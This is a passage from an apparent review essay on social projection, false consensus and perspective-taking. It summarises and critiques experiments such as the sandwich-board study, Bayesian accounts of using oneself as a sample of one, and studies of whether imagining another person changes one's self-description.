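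The meta-analysis supports the general idea behind Ames's model better than the replications do, but it tests a different claim, because belonging to the same group is only one reason to feel similar to someone. Woo and Mitchell (2020), in *Simulation*, tried to separate group membership from feeling similar in three studies with 193 American adults. Participants rated how well 100 statements, such as "enjoy singing in the shower", applied to themselves, to a member of their own group and to a member of another group. The groups were liberals and conservatives in the first study, and people born on odd and even dates in the second. In the third, the researchers assigned people to teams at random but told them that the teams reflected their personalities.

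Liberals and conservatives gave significantly different answers to only 8 of the 100 statements, and the random teams to none. Yet participants felt more similar to the member of their own group every time, even when all they shared was an even-numbered birthday.

The more similar a participant felt to one target than to the other, the more strongly her self-ratings predicted her ratings of that target. The standardized effects were .20, .14 and.23 in the three studies. Once Woo and Mitchell accounted for felt similarity, group membership added little, with effects of .04, about zero and .08. The direction of the .04 effect is unclear. Woo and Mitchell say that liberals and conservatives projected more onto their own side, but under the coding they describe, the published coefficient implies slightly more projection onto the other side.

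Participants reported how similar they felt to each target only after they had finished all the ratings. Someone who has just attributed dozens of her own answers to a stranger will naturally report that they have a lot in common. Felt similarity may therefore be partly a result of projection, and the large effects don't establish that it is the cause. The randomly assigned teams provide better evidence, because participants' self-ratings still predicted their ratings of a teammate more strongly than their ratings of an outsider. This effect is small, though, and it comes from people who paid attention to the labels, since Woo and Mitchell excluded 63 people across the three studies who had misidentified a target's political side or someone's team.

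Whether people are right to project more onto those who seem similar is a separate question from whether they do it.

### Cooperation, liking and power

Similarity also tends to come with other things that affect projection, such as liking. The experiments with liked and disliked faces showed the effect of liking, and a student who writes down what she has in common with a stranger may also come to like the stranger. *Of Caucasians, Asians, and Giraffes* (2015) proposes that liking is the key condition for projecting onto outgroups at all. Liking could therefore explain some of the difference between .42 and .08 in Ames's second study, and a replication with a pleasant enough dissimilar target might find no difference.

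Riketta and Sacramento instead varied whether two groups cooperated or competed. In their first experiment, 49 German students rated themselves on 17 pairs of adjectives and then read about two fictitious work groups, their own and another. The second experiment used the psychology departments of two real universities. In both, participants saw the other group as more like themselves when the groups cooperated. The researchers adjusted for how favorable each adjective was, so general goodwill toward a partner is unlikely to explain the result.

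Perceived similarity between the groups did not explain it either. Rivals can be very alike, and may be rivals because their similarity leads them to want the same thing. This finding counts against treating similarity as the only thing that triggers projection.

Power also changes which traits people project. In *The Power of Projection for Powerless and Powerful People*, Toma, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2017) had 50 students rate themselves on eight competence traits and eight warmth traits. The students then imagined working on a project as either the leader or a subordinate, and rated their imaginary colleague on the same traits. The weights below show how strongly self-ratings predicted ratings of the colleague.

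| | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined being the leader | .21 | .21 |
| Imagined being the subordinate | .38 | −.05 |

Leaders and subordinates did not differ reliably in how much they projected overall, but subordinates projected their warmth more than leaders did, and only leaders projected their competence. The two groups were also rating colleagues of different rank, since subordinates were rating a boss. In a second study, Toma and colleagues therefore had 75 students recall a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or a neutral event, and then rate a fictitious fellow student. Students who recalled having power again projected their warmth less than those who recalled lacking it (.13 against .35) and their competence more (.10 against −.07).

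These results suggest that any single projection score depends on which traits the statements describe. If the eight statements in one study are mostly about warmth and those in another mostly about competence, the same participants could appear to project strongly in the first and hardly at all in the second.

Averages over people can also mislead. A weight near zero, like Ames's .08 for dissimilar targets, might mean that hardly anyone projected, or that some participants projected while others assumed the target was their opposite. In *Counter-Projection in a Polarized Political Climate*, Denning (2022) studies this second tendency, in which people attribute to political opponents traits, morals and preferences contrary to their own. An earlier study by Riketta found both tendencies in a single sample. Students who saw a lot of conflict between their own field and business students described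 business students as unlike themselves, while those who saw little conflict described them as similar.

Actively imagining another person's perspective may reduce both projection and stereotyping. Woo and Mitchell describe experiments by Todd, Simpson and Tamir (2016) in which people took the perspective of someone who either shared or opposed their politics, then guessed that person's tastes unrelated to politics. Perspective-taking led them to see opponents as more like themselves and allies as less like themselves.

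## Accuracy studies: when using oneself as evidence works

If Anna projects onto Claire and Claire is in fact embarrassed, Anna has guessed right. Projection misleads her only when the two women differ, and if she knows little else about Claire, her own reaction may be the best information she has. Most of the experiments described so far could not test whether projection was accurate, because the researchers had no record of what the target thought. Accuracy studies compare people's guesses with real answers, usually those of a whole group.

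### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Each student privately ticked a box to accept or refuse, then estimated how many of their peers would accept. Sixty percent accepted. On average, those who accepted estimated that 62% of their peers would too, while those who refused estimated that 33% would accept.

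Other students answered a questionnaire about their habits, worries and opinions. On 32 of 34 items, students who placed themselves in a category thought it was more common than other students did. For example, supporters of women's liberation estimated that 57% of students supported it, while the rest estimated 33%. The effect is relative to other people's estimates, so a man who walks tightropes between skyscrapers may know that few people do the same and still think it less rare than others do.

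Later researchers have found the effect many times. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, cite a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about behavioral research, 42% of a sample had bought laundry detergent. Buyers guessed that 69% of the others had bought it, and non-buyers guessed 29%.

Ross and colleagues considered this a bias. Two groups who give different estimates of the same percentage can't both be right, and if people ignored their own choices, the estimates wouldn't differ.

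### One's own answer as a sample of one

The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied that people can be wrong without having reasoned badly. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain the point with an urn of colored chips. A woman draws a blue chip, and her fiancé draws nothing. She should expect more blue chips in the urn than he does. At least one of them will be wrong, but both have reasoned correctly from what they have seen.

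A person who knows her own answer has, in effect, a sample of one from the population. As Dawes (1999) points out, correlation is symmetric, so if the frequency of a behavior in a group is evidence about what one member will do, then what one member does is also evidence about the frequency.

The size of the justified effect follows from Bayes's rule. Let $p$ be the share of people who would wear the sandwich board, and suppose Anna starts out thinking that every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). She then realizes that she would wear it. This is more probable if most people would, so each value of $p$ gains weight in proportion to $p$ itself. Her new estimate is the weighted average

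$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p \, dp}{\int_0^1 p \, dp} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

In general, if she knows $n$ people's answers and $k$ of them agree, the expected share of agreement is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If Anna's only evidence is that she herself would refuse, $k$ is 0, $n$ is 1 and her estimate should be 1/3. If two people give opposite answers and each knows only their own, their estimates should therefore differ by 33 percentage points. The estimates of the students who accepted the sandwich board and those who refused it differed by 29 points, so by this standard they did not project too much.

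The detergent shoppers' estimates differed by 40 points, somewhat more than the formula justifies. A uniform prior also allows too large a difference, because most adults have some idea of how often people buy detergent, and the more they know, the less their own purchase should affect their estimates.

Suppose Anna learns the answers of 100 randomly chosen people, and 30 of them would wear the board. Her estimate should be 31/102, or .304. Counting her own agreement raises it to 32/103, or .311. The table gives the justified gap between the estimates of two people who know the same $m$ answers from others but would make opposite choices themselves. This gap is $1/(m+3)$.

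| Other people's answers known | Justified gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 |

One more answer should make almost no difference to a person or language model that has already read thousands of other people's answers.

The formula assumes that Anna and everyone whose answer she knows are random draws from the population she is judging, but people mostly know others like themselves. If Anna's friends share her taste for pranks, she may give her own answer no more weight than theirs and still overestimate how many people would wear the board. Some false consensus may come from a biased sample of acquaintances rather than from projection.

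Projecting tends to help because most people hold mostly common opinions. Krueger and Clement imagine four actors, two liked by 70% of moviegoers and two liked by 30%. If tastes for the different actors are unrelated, about 65% of moviegoers will have preferences that correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and only 8% will have preferences that correlate negatively. So a moviegoer who assumes that others share her tastes will usually do better than chance at guessing which actors are popular.

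### Too much weight on oneself

Krueger and Clement tested whether people project more than the evidence justifies. In their first experiment, 122 students agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality test and later estimated how many adults would agree with each. The researchers compared these estimates with national figures from the test manual. For "I would like to be a singer", the national figure was 43%. Students who agreed estimated 57% on average, and those who disagreed estimated 40%.

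For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave higher estimates than students who disagreed. Some students had read an explanation of the bias beforehand, some saw the correct percentage after each estimate, and some got both. None of this reliably reduced projection.

Students' estimates had an average correlation of .07 with the national figures. When Krueger and Clement statistically controlled for students' own answers, the correlation fell to .01. Projection thus supplied nearly all of the little accuracy the students had, even though they projected too much. The published averages imply that the statements a typical student agreed with were roughly 6 points more popular nationally than those she disagreed with, but that she estimated the difference at roughly 14 points.

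Part of that excess may have arisen because the students were supposed to estimate the views of American adults in general but pictured other students instead. In the second experiment, 61% of the students agreed with "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", compared with 47% nationally. A student who projected the right amount onto her classmates would look biased when the researchers compared her estimates with the national figures.

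The second experiment tested what people do with someone else's answer. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement about criticism and estimated how many people would agree. They also learned how another student, supposedly picked at random from a database, had answered, and guessed what that student's estimate would be. Finally, they gave their own estimate again.

When a student knows of one agreement and one disagreement, it shouldn't matter which is her own. But students who agreed when the other person disagreed gave a final estimate of 59%, while those who disagreed when the other person agreed gave 47%. Students' own answers shifted the final estimates by 21 points on average, and the other person's answer shifted them by about 10. With a uniform prior, each should have shifted them by 25. By that standard, the students gave their own answers about the right weight, and their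 main mistake was giving the other person's answer too little.

They did understand that other people project. They expected a student who agreed with the statement to give an estimate about 17 points higher than one who disagreed. Even after thinking about the question from the other student's position, they hardly changed their own estimates.

In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant by chance and learning that this person had agreed, then three such participants, then twenty. When they imagined twenty who had agreed, students who would have worn the sign themselves estimated 67%, and those who would have refused estimated 52%. The formula gives 96% and 91%, so both groups had learned too little from the twenty answers, and the gap between them was 15 points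 instead of 4.

Another 97 students made the same kind of judgment about an urn of red and blue chips. After seeing one blue chip, three-quarters of them still estimated that half the chips were blue, although they should have raised their estimate to 67%. Krueger and Clement conclude that people who project aren't reasoning statistically from themselves as a sample of one, because people largely ignore a sample of one chip. If they are right, people who know nothing about anyone else may reach a sensible estimate through a process that has little to do with sampling.

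Students in the sandwich-board study may have doubted that twenty people who all agreed to wear a silly sign were a random sample. If so, they had good reason to discount those twenty answers and let their own choice keep more of its weight. This explanation works less well for the urn study, where the instructions stated plainly that the draws were random.

As in the studies of ingroups, influence could also run from the group to the self. A student might decide that she would wear the sign because she thinks most people would. Krueger and Clement checked for this by asking some students for their own choice before they heard about the twenty and others afterwards. Of those who chose beforehand, 31% said they would wear the sign, compared with 43% of those who chose afterwards. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers treat the result as tentative support for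 the view that people's own choices shape their estimates. But the 12-point gap is in the direction we would expect from conformity, so the result does little to rule conformity out.

### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) propose a process that would make people project too much even when they know others differ from them. A person starts with her own view and adjusts it in small steps, stopping at the first guess that seems plausible for the other person.

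Suppose Anna would rate her own embarrassment at 8 and thinks Claire's could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 6. She starts her estimate for Claire at 8, adjusts down, and stops at 6. A thick-skinned person with the same beliefs about Claire starts at 1, adjusts up, and stops at 3. Both adjust in the right direction, but each stops at the edge of the plausible range closest to their own reaction.

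If correction takes effort, hurrying people should make them more egocentric. Epley and colleagues tested this with 96 students, who read stories about a man named Tom and then heard answering machine messages he had left. In one story, Tom goes to see a comedian a friend has recommended. Students read either that he loved the show or that he found the comedian arrogant and tedious. They then heard him tell another friend, in a fairly flat voice, how hilarious the comedian was. The students had to predict whether this friend, who didn't know what Tom thought of the show, would take the message as sarcastic.

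| | Tom had a bad experience | Tom had a good experience |
|---|---|---|
| Three seconds to answer | 66% | 28% |
| Told to take their time | 50% | 45% |

The percentages show how often students predicted that the listener would hear sarcasm. The listener didn't know about Tom's experience, so it should not have affected these predictions. It heavily influenced hurried students, while students who took their time corrected for it almost entirely. Hurried students also needed about a fifth of a second longer to predict an interpretation that differed from their own.

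The experiment gives good evidence that people need time to set aside what they know, but weaker evidence that they do so in small steps. A hurried student might sometimes answer the easier question of whether Tom was being sarcastic, and catch the mistake when she has longer to think. That would produce the same percentages without any gradual adjustment.

Epley and colleagues also found that rewarding accuracy improved people's estimates. They gave 61 students a cup of Coke and a cup of Pepsi, told them which was which, and asked what percentage of people could tell the drinks apart without this information. Students estimated 65% on average with no reward, and 54% when the most accurate guesser would win a $50 gift certificate. In an earlier test, half of the tasters who weren't told which was which had identified the drinks correctly.

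The warnings in Krueger and Clement's experiment had no such success, perhaps because their students had a harder problem. The cola tasters knew that, unlike other tasters, they had been told what was in the cups. A student who would like to be a singer has no comparable clue about how unusual that wish is.

For attitudes, the main evidence of adjustment is the slowing that *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* reported for similar targets. *Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* calls this method limited and says its robustness had not been well examined.

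People can be less likely to correct for their own perspective with friends than with strangers. Carter, Epley and colleagues had participants follow directions from either a friend or a stranger, with some objects visible only to the participant. Those following a friend's directions were more likely to look at and reach for an object that the friend couldn't see. The researchers suggest that people keep track of a stranger's perspective because they know they must, but make less effort to do so with friends. Anna may be able to use her own taste in movies to predict a friend's, but she can't assume that the friend sees what she sees.

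### Sharing a situation or reading a face

When Claire is in the room, Anna can also look at her. PsyPost's *To understand others' minds, 'being' them beats reading them* (2017) describes experiments in which Zhou, Majka and Epley compared the two sources of information. Twelve people rated how they felt about 50 pictures, from very negative to positive, while a webcam recorded their faces. Another 73 people then guessed the ratings. Some looked at the pictures, some watched the recordings, and some did both.

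People who saw the pictures were much more accurate than people who saw only the faces, and seeing both was no better than seeing the pictures alone. The pictures still led to more accurate guesses when the people on camera had tried to make their reactions as readable as possible. When participants could choose which to see before each guess, they picked the pictures only about 48% of the time.

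In the last experiment, people tried to work out how they themselves had felt about pictures a month earlier. Here too, they expected to do better by watching recordings of their own expressions, but they did better by looking at the pictures again.

These experiments favor using oneself as a guide, but they don't test imagination. The guessers saw the same pictures the others had seen, whereas Anna must imagine Claire's breakup from what Claire has told her. The pictures may also have helped in ways that didn't depend on the guesser's own feelings. A surgeon who no longer minds the sight of a wound can still tell that most people will dislike a photograph of one.

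### When each strategy fails

Projection and stereotyping go wrong for different reasons, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose Anna has to guess how embarrassed a randomly chosen surgeon would be after a rejection. Surgeons' real ratings have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If Anna guesses $g$, her expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + (g - \mu)^2$$

The first term reflects how much surgeons differ from one another and is the same whatever she guesses. The second depends on how far her guess is from the true average. In this invented example, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.

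| Basis for the guess | Guess | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's own, unusually strong reaction | 8 | 13 |
| A more typical person's own reaction | 5.5 | 4.25 |
| A mildly exaggerated belief that surgeons are tough | 3 | 8 |
| A wildly exaggerated belief that surgeons are tough | 1 | 20 |
| Halfway between Anna's reaction and the mild stereotype | 5.5 | 4.25 |

Projection is inaccurate here when the perceiver is unusual, and stereotyping is inaccurate when the belief about the group is wrong. Anna's estimate is most accurate when she averages the two, because her own reaction is too high and her stereotype is too low, so the errors offset each other. Averaging would help less if both were too high.

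Projection can be more accurate than relying on the group average when the target is unusual. If Claire would rate her embarrassment at 8, even an accurate belief about the average surgeon misses by 3 points, while Anna's projection is exactly right. Unusual people can therefore read each other well by projecting if they are unusual in the same way. This is the best case for Ames's model, in which people project when a target seems similar.

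In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) measured how the target affects the value of projection. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their spouse. Of those predicting consumers' attitudes, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting their peers' attitudes and 24% of those predicting their spouse's. Overall, 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight.

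Krueger and Clement's first experiment asked about the general adult population, which is most like Hoch's group of consumers. In both cases, people projected too much onto a broad public that differed from them in many ways, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hoch also found that some people who overestimated agreement would still have been more accurate if they had relied more on themselves, because they were poor at finding other information about the target and using it consistently.

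So people should project more onto some targets than others, but they need to know which ones. Woo and Mitchell tested whether feeling similar to a target is a good guide. They compared participants' guesses about each target with the average answers of real participants in the target's group. The more similar participants felt to one target than to the other, the more accurate they were about that target's group.

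Woo and Mitchell read these results almost as evidence against projecting selectively. They suggest that participants may have been wrong to project less onto people who seemed dissimilar. The groups gave almost the same answers to the 100 statements, so participants had little reason to treat a target from the other group differently, and they were less accurate about the people who seemed dissimilar.

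The suggestion is plausible for those statements, but the researchers did not ask anyone to project more and then check whether accuracy improved. They also chose statements that had little to do with politics. On gun control, a liberal who assumed conservatives shared her views would do much worse than one who relied on a stereotype. The targets were labeled photographs rather than people who had answered the questions, so the studies measured accuracy about groups, not individuals.

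Beliefs about groups can also be out of date. Woo and Mitchell describe a 2019 study by Mor and colleagues in which people from individualistic cultures predicted how strongly people in China hold individualistic values. The more participants assumed that Chinese people were like them in this respect, the more accurate their predictions were.

People whose own views are unusual ought to project less than others, but the evidence suggests that they don't. In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, how much students projected had practically no correlation (.003) with how representative their answers were, so the students with the least representative answers made the largest projection errors. In Woo and Mitchell's exploratory analyses, participants with atypical attitudes also did not consistently project less, and they were especially inaccurate about targets who seemed similar to them.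 People have to pay attention to others' answers to find out that their own views are unusual, and Krueger and Clement's students neglected those answers.

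## Experiments comparing self-descriptions after perspective-taking

In most of the experiments so far, Anna described herself only so that researchers had something to compare with her description of other people. To detect absorption, researchers have to ask people to describe themselves after imagining someone else.

Galinsky, Ku and Wang (2005), in *Perspective-Taking and Self-Other Overlap*, argue that perspective-taking works in both directions. On their account, people who imagine being an old man see more of themselves in old people, and so stereotype them less. They also see more of the old man in themselves, and so come to resemble the stereotype. Galinsky and colleagues think both effects help people get along, because the first reduces prejudice and the second leads people to behave more as they expect the other person to behave.

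The same exercise can, without contradiction, weaken people's stereotype of a group and lead them to apply it to themselves. Suppose Anna rates herself 2 for forgetfulness and old people 6. Projection might lower her rating of old people to 5, while absorption might raise her rating of herself to 3. Together, these changes would narrow the gap between her ratings from 4 points to 2.

Two experiments by Galinsky and Ku (2004) add some evidence for projection to that from the experiments on the elderly described earlier. In both, perspective-taking improved people's opinion of a stereotyped group only if they had high self-esteem. Projection predicts this, because people who think badly of themselves have no favorable self-view to project onto the group. If perspective-taking simply made people warm to the group, it is less clear why their self-esteem would matter.

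### Imagining a cheerleader or a professor

One experiment that found evidence of absorption had participants look at a photograph of a cheerleader holding pom-poms and write about a day in her life. Some wrote as if they were the cheerleader, while others tried to keep stereotypes out of their essays. Participants then rated how attractive and sexy they felt at that moment, and those who had imagined being the cheerleader rated themselves higher.

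The comparison is weak because people who have just spent several minutes trying not to think about beauty may feel less attractive than usual. Follow-up studies used photographs of an African American man and an elderly man, and added a group who wrote about the man's day with no special instructions. Perspective-takers attributed more of the stereotypical traits to themselves than either other group did. After imagining the African American man, they rated themselves as more athletic and rhythmic, but also louder and more aggressive. The unflattering ratings are evidence that the exercise did more than make people feel better about themselves.

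*Perspective takers behave more stereotypically* (Galinsky, Wang and Ku, 2008) extended this work with nine studies. In Myers's summary, people who had imagined being a professor rated themselves as smarter and more analytical. Participants also did better on an analytic task after imagining a professor and worse after imagining a cheerleader. *Perception through a perspective-taking lens* (Ku, Wang and Galinsky, 2010) reported that people who took an elderly man's perspective became more conservative but judged others as less dependent, as the two-direction account predicts.

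### Absorbing a person or a stereotype

A photograph reveals very little about a person's character. If Anna feels sexier after imagining the cheerleader, that feeling came from her own ideas about cheerleaders, because she had no other information. Myers points out that only one of the nine studies gave participants anything more than a photograph, namely a recording of a professor describing a typical day. Participants therefore probably had to rely on stereotypes, whereas in ordinary life they would usually know more about the person.

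The participants also never rated the target. The researchers chose the stereotypical traits in a pretest, so the results can't show whether a given participant's self-description became more like her own view of the cheerleader.

Myers also objects that nobody measured the participants' self-descriptions before the exercise. This is less serious than it sounds, because if researchers assign people to groups at random, a reliable difference between the groups afterward is good evidence that the instructions caused it. But researchers can't tell from a group average whose self-descriptions changed or in which direction. If Anna already thinks she is more analytical than the average professor, absorption should lower her self-rating, whereas a general boost in confidence would raise it.

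Laurent (2010), in *Perspective Taking, Stereotyping, Prejudice, and Behavioral Explanations*, describes another possibility from Wheeler and colleagues' work on priming. Thinking about a professor might remind Anna of times when she was clever herself. She would then describe herself as smarter because different memories had come to mind, not because she had taken on the professor's traits. People who wrote about the elderly or African American man without special instructions were also thinking about the stereotype, but they changed less, so having a stereotype in mind doesn't fully explain the change. But perspective-takers repeatedly write "I" next to stereotypical actions, which might be an especially strong reminder of the parts of themselves that match.

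Galinsky and colleagues cite a study that depends less on stereotypes. Tiedens and Jimenez (2003) had people imagine interacting with someone they knew. Participants saw themselves as more agreeable after imagining an agreeable person and more quarrelsome after imagining a quarrelsome one.

According to Myers, participants in Goldstein and Cialdini (2007) took the perspective of a fellow undergraduate of their own sex, then observed that person freely choosing to do something that revealed a trait. Participants became more likely to claim the trait for themselves, and their own behavior changed accordingly. Goldstein and Cialdini call this vicarious self-perception. People learn what they are like partly by noticing what they do, and those who feel merged with another person may treat that person's actions as evidence about themselves. In Goldstein and Cialdini's second study, participants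 who felt more similar to the target took on more of the target's traits.

This is better evidence of absorption than the photographs, because the trait came from something the target did. But the effect may not extend far beyond people who are already alike. Goldstein and Cialdini accept that people are less likely to take on a trait that conflicts with how they see themselves.

### Myers's interview with a researcher

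Myers designed his third study to deal with both the photographs and the missing baseline. The target was Tom, the middle-aged academic mentioned earlier. He was a real person who answered questions about his job honestly in a seven-minute filmed interview.

At least five days before seeing the film, 118 students rated themselves online on 16 attributes. Eight were typical of researchers, such as "methodological" and "critical of others", and eight were untypical, such as "carefree" and "impulsive". The students also rated how far they agreed with 11 statements, including one that pay would be their main consideration in choosing a job. Myers and Tom had written the statements together to capture beliefs that Tom implied in the interview but did not state outright.

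In the laboratory, students watched Tom while either imagining his feelings or staying objective. They then rated themselves again and rated Tom, in random order. For each student, Myers ran a regression predicting the second self-ratings from the first and from the ratings of Tom, which reverses Ames's method. A high weight on the ratings of Tom means that the student's new answers resembled what she thought Tom would say, even after allowing for her earlier answers.

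The instruction to imagine Tom's feelings did not significantly affect how far students moved towards him in their beliefs (p = .35) or attributes (p = .31). Students who reported trying harder to imagine his feelings did not move further either (the correlations were .07 for beliefs and −.02 for attributes).

The instruction changed how students saw Tom, although it had no detectable effect on how they saw themselves. Those who imagined his feelings reported more sympathy for him than the observers did (an average of 4.47 against 3.57 on a 9-point scale) and had a more positive attitude towards him. They also gave him 64.3% of the positive adjectives they had earlier marked for themselves, compared with 55.7% among the observers.

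Even the change in how students described Tom may reflect liking rather than projection, because those who imagined his feelings applied slightly fewer of their own negative adjectives to him than observers did (22.5% against 25.4%).

The study also provides only limited evidence against absorption. With 118 students in two groups, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about half a standard deviation or larger, and weights estimated from 11 or 16 ratings are noisy.

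Myers suspects that Tom was too unlike the students. The interview also left them little room to invent a Tom who resembled them. Someone looking at a photograph of an old man can imagine being old herself, and so imagine a man with many of her own traits. If the photograph studies worked this way, people may have to project some of their own traits onto someone before they absorb any of that person's traits.

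### Felt closeness and belief change

Felt closeness did predict movement towards Tom. When students described their own beliefs a second time, those who scored higher on measures such as the overlapping circles gave answers more like the ones they attributed to him (r = .24). This link remained after Myers adjusted for sympathy and liking, but a similar link for attributes did not.

Myers interprets the link as evidence that closeness leads people to take on another person's beliefs. But he did not manipulate closeness, and students rated themselves and Tom in the same session. Suppose Anna rates the importance of patience at 9 online, then gives both herself and Tom a 7 in the laboratory the following week. She may have decided that Tom would say 7 and lowered her own rating to match. Or she may have become less patient during a bad week and assumed that Tom felt the same. Both count as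 movement towards Tom in the regression, although the second is projection.

Projection would also explain why closeness mattered. The experiments with liked and disliked faces showed that people project more onto someone they like. Students who felt close to Tom may therefore have been more likely to assume he shared whatever they believed that day, which would produce the correlation of .24 even if Tom had not influenced them.

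Myers could have reduced this problem by getting the description of Tom from someone other than the student herself. Tom could have rated the statements, or Myers could have averaged the other students' ratings of him. If students who felt close to Tom had moved towards those ratings, projection would be a much less likely explanation.

### Imagining a racist

Myers says it would be bad if listening to a Ku Klux Klan member easily swayed people's beliefs, and suggests that needing to feel some initial closeness may protect against this. Laurent tested a similar idea in three studies.

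In the first experiment, 102 students saw a photograph of a man with a shaved head, wearing a T-shirt that read "WHITE PRIDE". One group wrote about a day in his life as if they were him, and another wrote about his day in the third person. A third group wrote about a day in their own lives and saw the photograph only later. Every essay had to include certain events, such as joining restaurant employees who were laughing about their Black manager and talking about affirmative action.

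The students who wrote as the man produced the most racist essays, but the three groups did not differ on average on six measures of prejudice taken afterward. The measures included questionnaires, two timed sorting tasks that test how strongly people associate Black names with negative words or stereotypes, and how far students sat from a backpack that supposedly belonged to a Black participant. Students apparently wrote in the man's voice without measurably adopting his attitudes, but with about 34 students in each group, the study was likely to miss any effect smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

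Writing as the man also seems to have made students feel less connected to him. Only 13 of the 35 students who wrote as him reported feeling even slightly merged with him, compared with 17 of the 32 who wrote about him in the third person and 23 of the 34 who wrote about themselves. Among those who wrote as him, students who felt more merged scored higher on explicit racism (r = .38). The correlation was weaker in the other two groups, but not significantly. Laurent had no earlier measure of the students' racial attitudes, so those who felt some connection with the man may already have been more prejudiced.

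In one of the sorting tasks, students who wrote as the man and were strongly motivated to avoid prejudice for their own reasons showed more automatic stereotyping than the other groups, while those with weak motivation showed less. Laurent suggests that the strongly motivated students tried to suppress racist thoughts after the essay, which made the thoughts return. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the weakly motivated students stereotyped less than people who had never imagined being the man. If students were absorbing his attitudes, we would expect the weakly motivated ones to resist least.

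In the second study, 101 students read about a likable woman with subtly racist attitudes. As in the first study, taking her perspective had no average effect, but perspective-takers who were motivated by what others would think of them scored higher on explicit racism. Both the kind of motivation and the measure differed from those in the first study, so the second study does not replicate the first.

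The third study used the man in the photograph again and provided another 101 students with information about how he had come to hold his views. Students who took his perspective and also had this information did score higher on explicit racism. Feeling merged with him, rather than thinking better of him, statistically accounted for the increase.

This is Laurent's best evidence for absorption, and it suggests that people need some reason for a repellent attitude before adopting it. But persuasion could produce the same result. Someone trying hard to imagine the man's life will probably read his history more attentively and find it more convincing, even if she doesn't absorb his attitudes in any other way.

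### When an effect appears only through overlap

Laurent and Myers later reached a more positive conclusion in *I know you're me, but who am I?* (2011), which reports two studies, one with a researcher as the target and the other with a racist. In both, perspective-taking affected how much overlap people perceived between themselves and the target, and this overlap predicted changes in how they described themselves. The changes were in researcher-related attributes and beliefs in the first study, and in attitudes towards African Americans in the second.

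This need not conflict with the lack of average effects in the dissertations. Suppose imagining Tom's feelings increases felt closeness by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of closeness moves self-ratings towards him by 0.2. The effect of the instruction that runs through closeness is then

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small by comparing self-ratings directly, a researcher would need about 1,600 people in each group. Each of the two steps is larger than their product, so a much smaller study might detect both.

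The second step is weaker because researchers can randomly assign people to imagine Tom's feelings, but not to feel close to him. The link between closeness and self-description is therefore still a correlation, which projection could explain, as it could in Myers's dissertation. Laurent and Myers also found that overlap accounted for more positive views of the targets, as we would expect if people credited targets they felt close to with their own good qualities. The paper also may not add much independent evidence, because its targets closely resemble those in the dissertations.

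### Adjusting to a partner's views

More recent experiments came closer to a social situation. In *The effects of perspective taking primes on the social tuning*, Skorinko, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2023) studied whether people align their views with those of someone they are dealing with, which psychologists call social tuning. Participants learned something about a partner's views. In most of the experiments, some participants also unscrambled sentences such as "I see the world through her eyes", while others unscrambled neutral ones. Participants then privately described themselves or their racial attitudes. The table compares the two groups when the partner's views were on display.

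| Participants | Sign of the partner's views | Rating | Perspective-taking prime | Neutral prime | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 women | Questionnaire with traditional answers about women | Own femininity | 4.9 | 4.5 | .045 |
| 71 women | Choice to defend traditional roles for wives | Own femininity | 5.2 | 4.7 | .004 |
| 62 women | Feminist "Rosie the Riveter" T-shirt | Own femininity | 4.9 | 5.2 | .052 |
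| 109 students | "Eracism" T-shirt | Egalitarian racial attitudes | 5.6 | 5.1 | .052 |
| 83 students | The same T-shirt, and news that students are prejudiced | Egalitarian racial attitudes | 5.1 | 4.7 | .044 |
| 75 students | The same T-shirt, and a false test result showing prejudice | Egalitarian racial attitudes | 4.7 | 4.0 | .015 |

All six differences are toward the partner's apparent views, which is some evidence for absorption. But most of the p-values are close to .05, and response-time measures of self-views or racial attitudes showed no effect in any of the four experiments that included them.

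In the last two experiments, the effect also disappeared when participants heard that students were egalitarian or received a test result indicating that they themselves were. Skorinko and colleagues suggest that, in the first case, people who already share a partner's views have less need to adjust. The perspective-takers may instead have been defending themselves against a suggestion of prejudice, which they could do without absorbing anything from the person in the T-shirt.

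It isn't clear that participants took the partner's perspective. The sentences did not mention the partner, and the two groups gave similar answers when asked how much they had tried to see things from the partner's point of view. The T-shirts also conveyed little about the experimenter's views. Participants thought she valued traditional women about as much when she wore the Rosie the Riveter shirt as when she wore a plain one, and the "Eracism" shirt made no significant difference to how egalitarian she seemed.

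The two experiments with traditional partners have a further problem, because the "feminine" traits included "caring", "compassionate" and "emotional". In the second, women in the perspective-taking group had just imagined being in the shoes of a friend who was having a rough day, which gave them reason to describe themselves as caring whatever their partner believed. This can't explain all three results, because the one with the Rosie the Riveter shirt was in the opposite direction.

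The women in that second experiment also rated their partner on the same traits. They recognized that she valued traditional women, but rated her femininity at only 3.9 on average, compared with 5.0 for their own. By raising their self-ratings, perspective-taking therefore made their self-descriptions more like the kind of woman their partner seemed to approve of, but less like their description of the partner herself.

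## Before-and-after measurements of the self

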